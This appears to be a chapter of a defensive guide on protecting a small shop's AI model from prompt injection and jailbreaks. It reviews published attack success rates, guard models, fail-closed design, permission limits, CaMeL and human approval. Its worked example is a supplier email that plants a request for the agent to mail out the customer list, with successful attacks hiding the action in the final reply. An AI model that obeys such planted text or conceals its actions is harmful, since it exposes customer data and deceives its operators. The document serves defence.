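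Nasr and colleagues tested detectors that other people can also obtain or use, so their results for detectors don't settle how much private fine-tuning helps. Their closest evidence comes from Meta SecAlign, a main model trained to resist injections. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded against it 2% of the time, and adaptive attacks 96%. They conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not prepare a model for new ones. A larger collection isn't necessarily better. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and that a big collection may be one attack repeated many times. That result concerns agents, but a shop that fine-tunes a guard could make the same mistake.

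The shop loses nothing by hiding the scores, but doing so achieves little if the guard is an unmodified download. If the guard is private, outsiders see at most its verdicts. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest still produced 123 successful injections against detectors under the strictest conditions, so limited feedback does not stop skilled attackers, though it may slow them down.

Limits on repeated attempts should work best with a private guard, because the attacker then has to make the failed attempts on the shop's own system. Nasr and colleagues gave attackers ample resources because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. The count of 123 successes does not show how many attempts each one needed, which the shop would want to know before setting a limit. The limit also has to apply to suppliers' emails, where an attacker can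 change the sender's address more easily than a customer can open a new account.

Updates can close known weaknesses. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the second version splits text into tokens differently from the first to resist one class of evasion, and Meta asks outsiders to report further weaknesses. Nasr and colleagues cite the LlamaFirewall paper for the Prompt Guard they tested, which suggests that they attacked this improved version, and they still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Frequent updates might still spoil an attack rehearsed on an older version. But attackers can download a public update on the day it appears, and they may learn what the old version misses by comparing the two, which could leave operators who are slow to update worse off than before.

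The shop can test whether its own changes help by hiring testers and giving them everything an attacker might learn, including the name of the original guard. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies go further and tell testers about every defence in the system. The shop could run the test once with its fine-tuned weights disclosed and once without, and record how many attempts the testers need before their first success. If the two numbers are similar, keeping the weights private adds little protection.

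## Limiting the harm when a guard misses

Suppose the shop's injection detector scores the kettle email below its threshold. The assistant reads the new prices and then the request to send the customer list to an outside address. The list leaks only if the main model obeys the request, the assistant has access to both the list and outgoing mail, and nobody stops the message before it goes out. The operator can add a safeguard at each of these points.

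### Whether the main model obeys

The main model may ignore the planted request. Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing and monitoring for AI agents, ran a public competition with AI companies and government institutes to measure how often this happens. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026) report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each attempt was one piece of text that an agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it.

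Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model was immune. The organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters, so these rates are for models without guards. Participants saw the conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas the sender of the kettle email would have to guess what the shop's assistant can do. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools, as the shop's does, at an average rate of 4.8%.

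Participants attacked four open-weight models: Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 VL 235B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Meta's SecAlign 70B. Attacks on Kimi succeeded 4.8% of the time. At least one attack succeeded against DeepSeek in every scenario used to test it, but against Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios. Participants also found at least 217 successful attacks on SecAlign, even though it was trained to resist prompt injection.

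Dziemian and colleagues then reran a selection of successful attacks on every model. These worked 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, 30% against Kimi K2 Thinking and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models at least 44% of the time, while none of the attacks from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An organization that runs an open-weight model therefore has to worry about attacks developed against other models too.

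Some newer open-weight models resist hijacking better. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked it (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It also resisted an automated attacker for longer than the other open-weight models tested, though not for as long as the American closed models. The automated test covered only one attacker goal and one way of planting the malicious text.

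Results were less encouraging in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), where attacks that tamper with the user's task succeeded 17.4% of the time against Kimi K2.5 and 23.2% against DeepSeek V3.1. A "sandwich" prompt, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, reduced these rates to 10.3% and 16.6%. The shop could add such a prompt at almost no cost.

Small models can be much more vulnerable to prompt injection. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found that injections in documents succeeded 84% to 90% of the time against three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. The three models are fairly old, but a small business might still choose one because it runs on a single graphics card.

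A low attack success rate doesn't always mean that a model resists attacks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports rates of 30.9% for a model it calls OSS-120B and 66.2% for GPT-5.2, but attributes the lower rate to the open model's limited context, which made it miss some of the planted text. Training a model to resist attacks can also make it less useful. In *SecFid*, two Llama models with SecAlign training scored 99.3% for security but only 71% to 74% for preserving harmless content. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence scored 47.8% for security and 96.5% for preserving harmless content.

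### Two layers and a hundred attempts

Suppose, for illustration, that a guard catches 70% of planted instructions and a fairly resistant main model follows 2% of those that pass. Each attempt then has a 0.6% chance of success (0.30 × 0.02). Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 45% (1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰), compared with about 87% without the guard (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The guard roughly halves the risk, but a 45% chance of losing its customer list is still too high for any shop.

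The calculation also overstates the guard's benefit, because it assumes that the model is no more likely to obey attacks the guard misses than attacks the guard catches. An instruction worded like ordinary business could fool both the guard and the model. If every attack that would work on the model also got past the guard, the success rate would be 2% per attempt, and the guard would add no protection.

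An attacker who rehearses on a public guard can cause this deliberately. If the model obeys 2% of the emails that pass the guard, 100 such emails again give the attacker an 87% chance of at least one success. If a small model obeyed 90% of injections, each attempt would have a 27% chance of success even if the guard still caught 70%, and five attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success.

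Treating repeated attempts as independent has the opposite effect in published tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan results for up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, and Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces a later comparison. The table's last column shows what the single-attempt rate would imply if attempts were independent.

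| Model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured chance of at least one success | Chance if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured chances are lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Repeated attempts at a hard scenario mostly fail, while attacks on an easy one succeed sooner than the average success rate would imply. The shop doesn't know in advance whether its stock updates are easy or hard to attack.

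Successful attacks on Claude and GPT models in the competition worked at least half the time when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. One template worked, with only small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds an email that works could therefore send it to many shops.

According to VentureBeat's figures, an attacker who made up to 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 had a 57.1% chance of succeeding at least once with Anthropic's safeguards on, compared with 78.6% without them. That is a smaller reduction than in the invented example.

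### Checking what the assistant proposes to do

If the main model follows the instructions in the email, it proposes a tool call that sends the customer list to the attacker. A guard that checks actions can still stop this call. The harmful step is now explicit, so it should be easier to recognise than a businesslike sentence in an email.

Guards that judge actions still make many mistakes. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guards on 324 proposed actions by agents that operate a computer. Each guard received the user's instruction, the screen state and the proposed action, and had to label the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best guard, built on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right 79.9% of the time. Its published scores imply that it labelled about 69% of the unsafe actions as unsafe.

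Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then tested this guard with a live agent on 45 tasks, each with a hidden hazard. In one, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the agent must do so without deleting the rest of the browsing history. When the guard blocked an action, it explained why and the agent could try again. The agent completed 37.8% of the tasks unsafely without the guard and 33.3% with it. The guard made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that would have been safe.

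These hazards came from ordinary tasks, not attackers. A guard might catch an attempt to send out a customer list more easily than an overbroad deletion, because sending the list has so little to do with stock records. A planted instruction to change the wrong supplier's prices would be more like OSGuard's harder cases.

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, report a somewhat larger benefit. They tested four closed models on 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, databases and system administration. Agents made unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of cases without a guard and 7.7% when the guard checked each call first. Letting the agent revise a blocked plan lowered the rate to 7.1%, though the further drop could be due to chance.

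Verma and colleagues, who work for the company that developed the guard, found no loss in completed tasks, although the check wrongly flagged 2.2% of cases. A check of the agent's text alone reduced unsafe calls to 8.1%, so the test did not show a clear advantage from examining the tool call itself.

Fixed rules can decide some actions without a model. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) separates actions that look clearly dangerous, such as a command to delete every file, from actions whose danger depends on their purpose. Rules handle the first kind with little compute, but the second kind is harder because a harmless and a harmful database query can look alike. On a test made up mainly of attacks of the second kind, rules were right 48% of the time and language-model judges about 84%. The shop could use rules to check recipients and refund amounts, and a judge to check whether an action fits the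 request.

### When the guard gives no answer

A guard can time out, crash or return an unreadable reply. If the software then lets the item through, it fails open, and if it stops the item, it fails closed. *Who Guards the Guard?*, a Brazilian study presented in 2026 by Quincozes, Souza and colleagues, measured the harm that failing open can do. Its guard was a language model that removed unnecessary details from tool calls and any instructions planted in tool outputs. If the guard did not reply in a fixed format, the software used the original text.

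The guard, which used four open-weight models in turn, failed to give a valid reply in 33 of 744 runs. The published counts imply that all 33 were successful attacks. Failing closed, which means blocking a run when the guard gives no valid reply, would have reduced the successful attacks from 255 to 222 out of 504 without blocking any of the 240 harmless runs. Most of the successful attacks would have remained because the guard missed them even when it gave a valid reply.

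Failing closed will cost more in a real deployment, because an outage stops harmless work too. An attacker could also send text that makes the guard fail in order to hold up the shop's business. The shop can limit the disruption by choosing a response for each checkpoint:

| Item awaiting a verdict | Response if the guard fails |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | Try again, then pass the chat to a member of staff |
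| Supplier's email | Leave it in a queue and process the other emails |
| Customer's request to see their own order | Show it through the ordinary order page, without the assistant |
| Refund or outgoing email | Hold it until the guard works or a person approves it |

A guard also gives no protection if the software never calls it. Quincozes and colleagues tested a hybrid defence in which fixed rules checked every item and the language model checked only those that looked suspicious. No attack succeeded in 228 runs on the cases they had used during development. They then froze the system and wrote 42 new attacks, of which 23 succeeded. The software had sent no items to the language model, so the hybrid performed the same as the rules alone. A shop with a two-stage guard should log which guard checked each item, so that it can notice if the second guard is never called.

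### Permissions that no email can change

For the kettle attack to work, the assistant needs access to the customer list and a way to send it out. The shop can run stock updates under an account that can read supplier emails and change prices but cannot access customer records or send mail. The attack will then fail even if the main model obeys the planted request.

Quincozes and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits in ordinary code, without asking a language model to interpret them. For the shop, this could mean:

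- An order tool that returns only the orders of the customer who has logged in, whatever order number the assistant supplies.
- A refund tool that looks up the price itself, pays only the original card and refuses to refund the same item twice.
- A stock tool that holds any price change above 20% for review.

The limit on price changes also helps against a false price, which an injection detector would let through. The order tool never gives the assistant customers' addresses, so a jailbreak cannot make the assistant reveal them. But the code protects only against actions that somebody thought to restrict. A customer might still talk the assistant into refunding a used kettle that they really bought, if the tool cannot check its condition.

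Tight permissions make the assistant less flexible. An employee who wants to update prices and write to a supplier would need two separate tasks, or approval to combine them. For a small shop, this inconvenience is probably worth accepting to keep supplier emails away from customer data.

### Planning before reading the email

Some work does require private data, untrusted text and outgoing messages in one task. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that isolate untrusted text from the agent's control flow, meaning the order in which it decides to do things. One that they cite is CaMeL, which *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced. CaMeL does not try to recognise an attack. It would handle the shop's stock update in four steps:

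1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a list of available tools, but not the emails. It writes a short program to fetch the day's supplier emails, extract the products and prices, and update the stock records.
2. A separate reading model receives each email and returns only the information that the program needs. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may receive it. A value calculated from a supplier's price keeps the supplier's label.
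4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the operator's rules. For example, a supplier's email may change only that supplier's prices, and customer records may go only to the customer concerned. If a call breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the user.

The email's request for the customer list cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the program without that request in its input. At worst, the reading model follows the email's instructions and returns a wrong price.

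The rules on data are necessary because a legitimate program can still send data to the wrong recipient. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a delivery schedule to the address given in a supplier's email. The program correctly includes a step that sends the schedule, but an attacker who can alter the email can choose who receives it. A rule about who may receive the schedule can stop this.

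On AgentDojo, the agent completed 77% of its tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Some loss is hard to avoid because if an employee writes "Do what the accountant's email asks", the planning model cannot write the steps without knowing what the email contains. The operator also has to write and update the rules.

CaMeL does not stop attacks that change only the content of an answer. If an employee asks for a summary of product reviews, a line planted in a review may still make the reading model describe a bad kettle as good. An outsider might also learn private information indirectly, for example by counting how many times the program contacts an outside website. Because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, it does not defend against a customer who attempts a jailbreak. The shop would still need a guard on the chat window and limits on refunds.

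### Asking a person

If the assistant has permission to send the customer list, the software can hold the message until an employee approves it. The employee should see the recipient, the attachment and the original request. Most people would notice a problem if they saw "Send customers.csv to an unknown outside address" next to the original request, "Update stock records".

The approval screen has to take these details from the tool call itself. The assistant's summary is unreliable after an attack, because most successful attacks in Gray Swan's competition had to leave the final reply looking innocent. Checking the full record afterwards is a poor substitute, since Dziemian and colleagues consider such records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

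The shop should also ask for approval rarely, so that employees do not start approving requests out of habit. It might let the assistant look up orders and make small price changes freely, but require approval for bulk exports, messages to new recipients and refunds above $100. The approver must know enough to judge the request. An employee who has never dealt with the supplier, for example, may not recognise a false address.

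### Logs and reversal

If the employee approves the message by mistake, or the shop never required approval, the shop can still use logs to find out which email started the attack, what the assistant read and what it sent. The software should write these logs where the assistant cannot edit them, and raise an alarm for specific events, such as an export of more than 50 customer records. The shop can then revoke the assistant's access, warn the customers and search for other emails from the same sender.

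How much harm the shop can undo depends on the action. It can restore yesterday's prices from a copy, though it may have sold some kettles too cheaply in the meantime. It can cancel a refund if the software waits an hour before paying. But it cannot recall a customer list once a stranger has received it, so it should put its strongest limits on anything that sends data outside the shop.

This advice still holds when the main model resists attacks well. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 test scenarios. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was impressed by an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, but still advised against any deployment in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. A more skilled attacker might succeed where those attempts failed.

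### Customers who keep trying

A customer attempting a jailbreak has to use the shop's chat window, so the shop can limit the number of attempts. In the invented example, where each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, a customer who gets five attempts before the shop suspends the account has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. Using twenty accounts with five attempts each raises that chance back to 45%, so the shop also has to make new accounts harder to use. It could allow refunds only to accounts with a delivered order, which would force the attacker to buy something with each new account.

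The shop can count attempts more accurately by including the main model's refusals and blocked tool calls as well as the guard's flags. Three refund requests that the software rejects because they exceed the limit may be better evidence of a customer's intent than one suspicious phrase. Honest customers also repeat themselves when an assistant misunderstands them, so the shop should first slow the chat down or pass it to an employee, and suspend the customer only after a person has looked at the chat.

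Limits on money work even when the shop fails to notice the attack. If each account can receive at most $100 in automatic refunds a month, a successful jailbreak costs the shop no more than that, however many times the customer repeats it. To limit the harm from planted instructions, the shop could similarly hold emails from unfamiliar addresses for an employee and cap the number of price changes one supplier can trigger in a day. An attacker who has taken over a real supplier's mailbox would get past the address check, but the cap would still apply.
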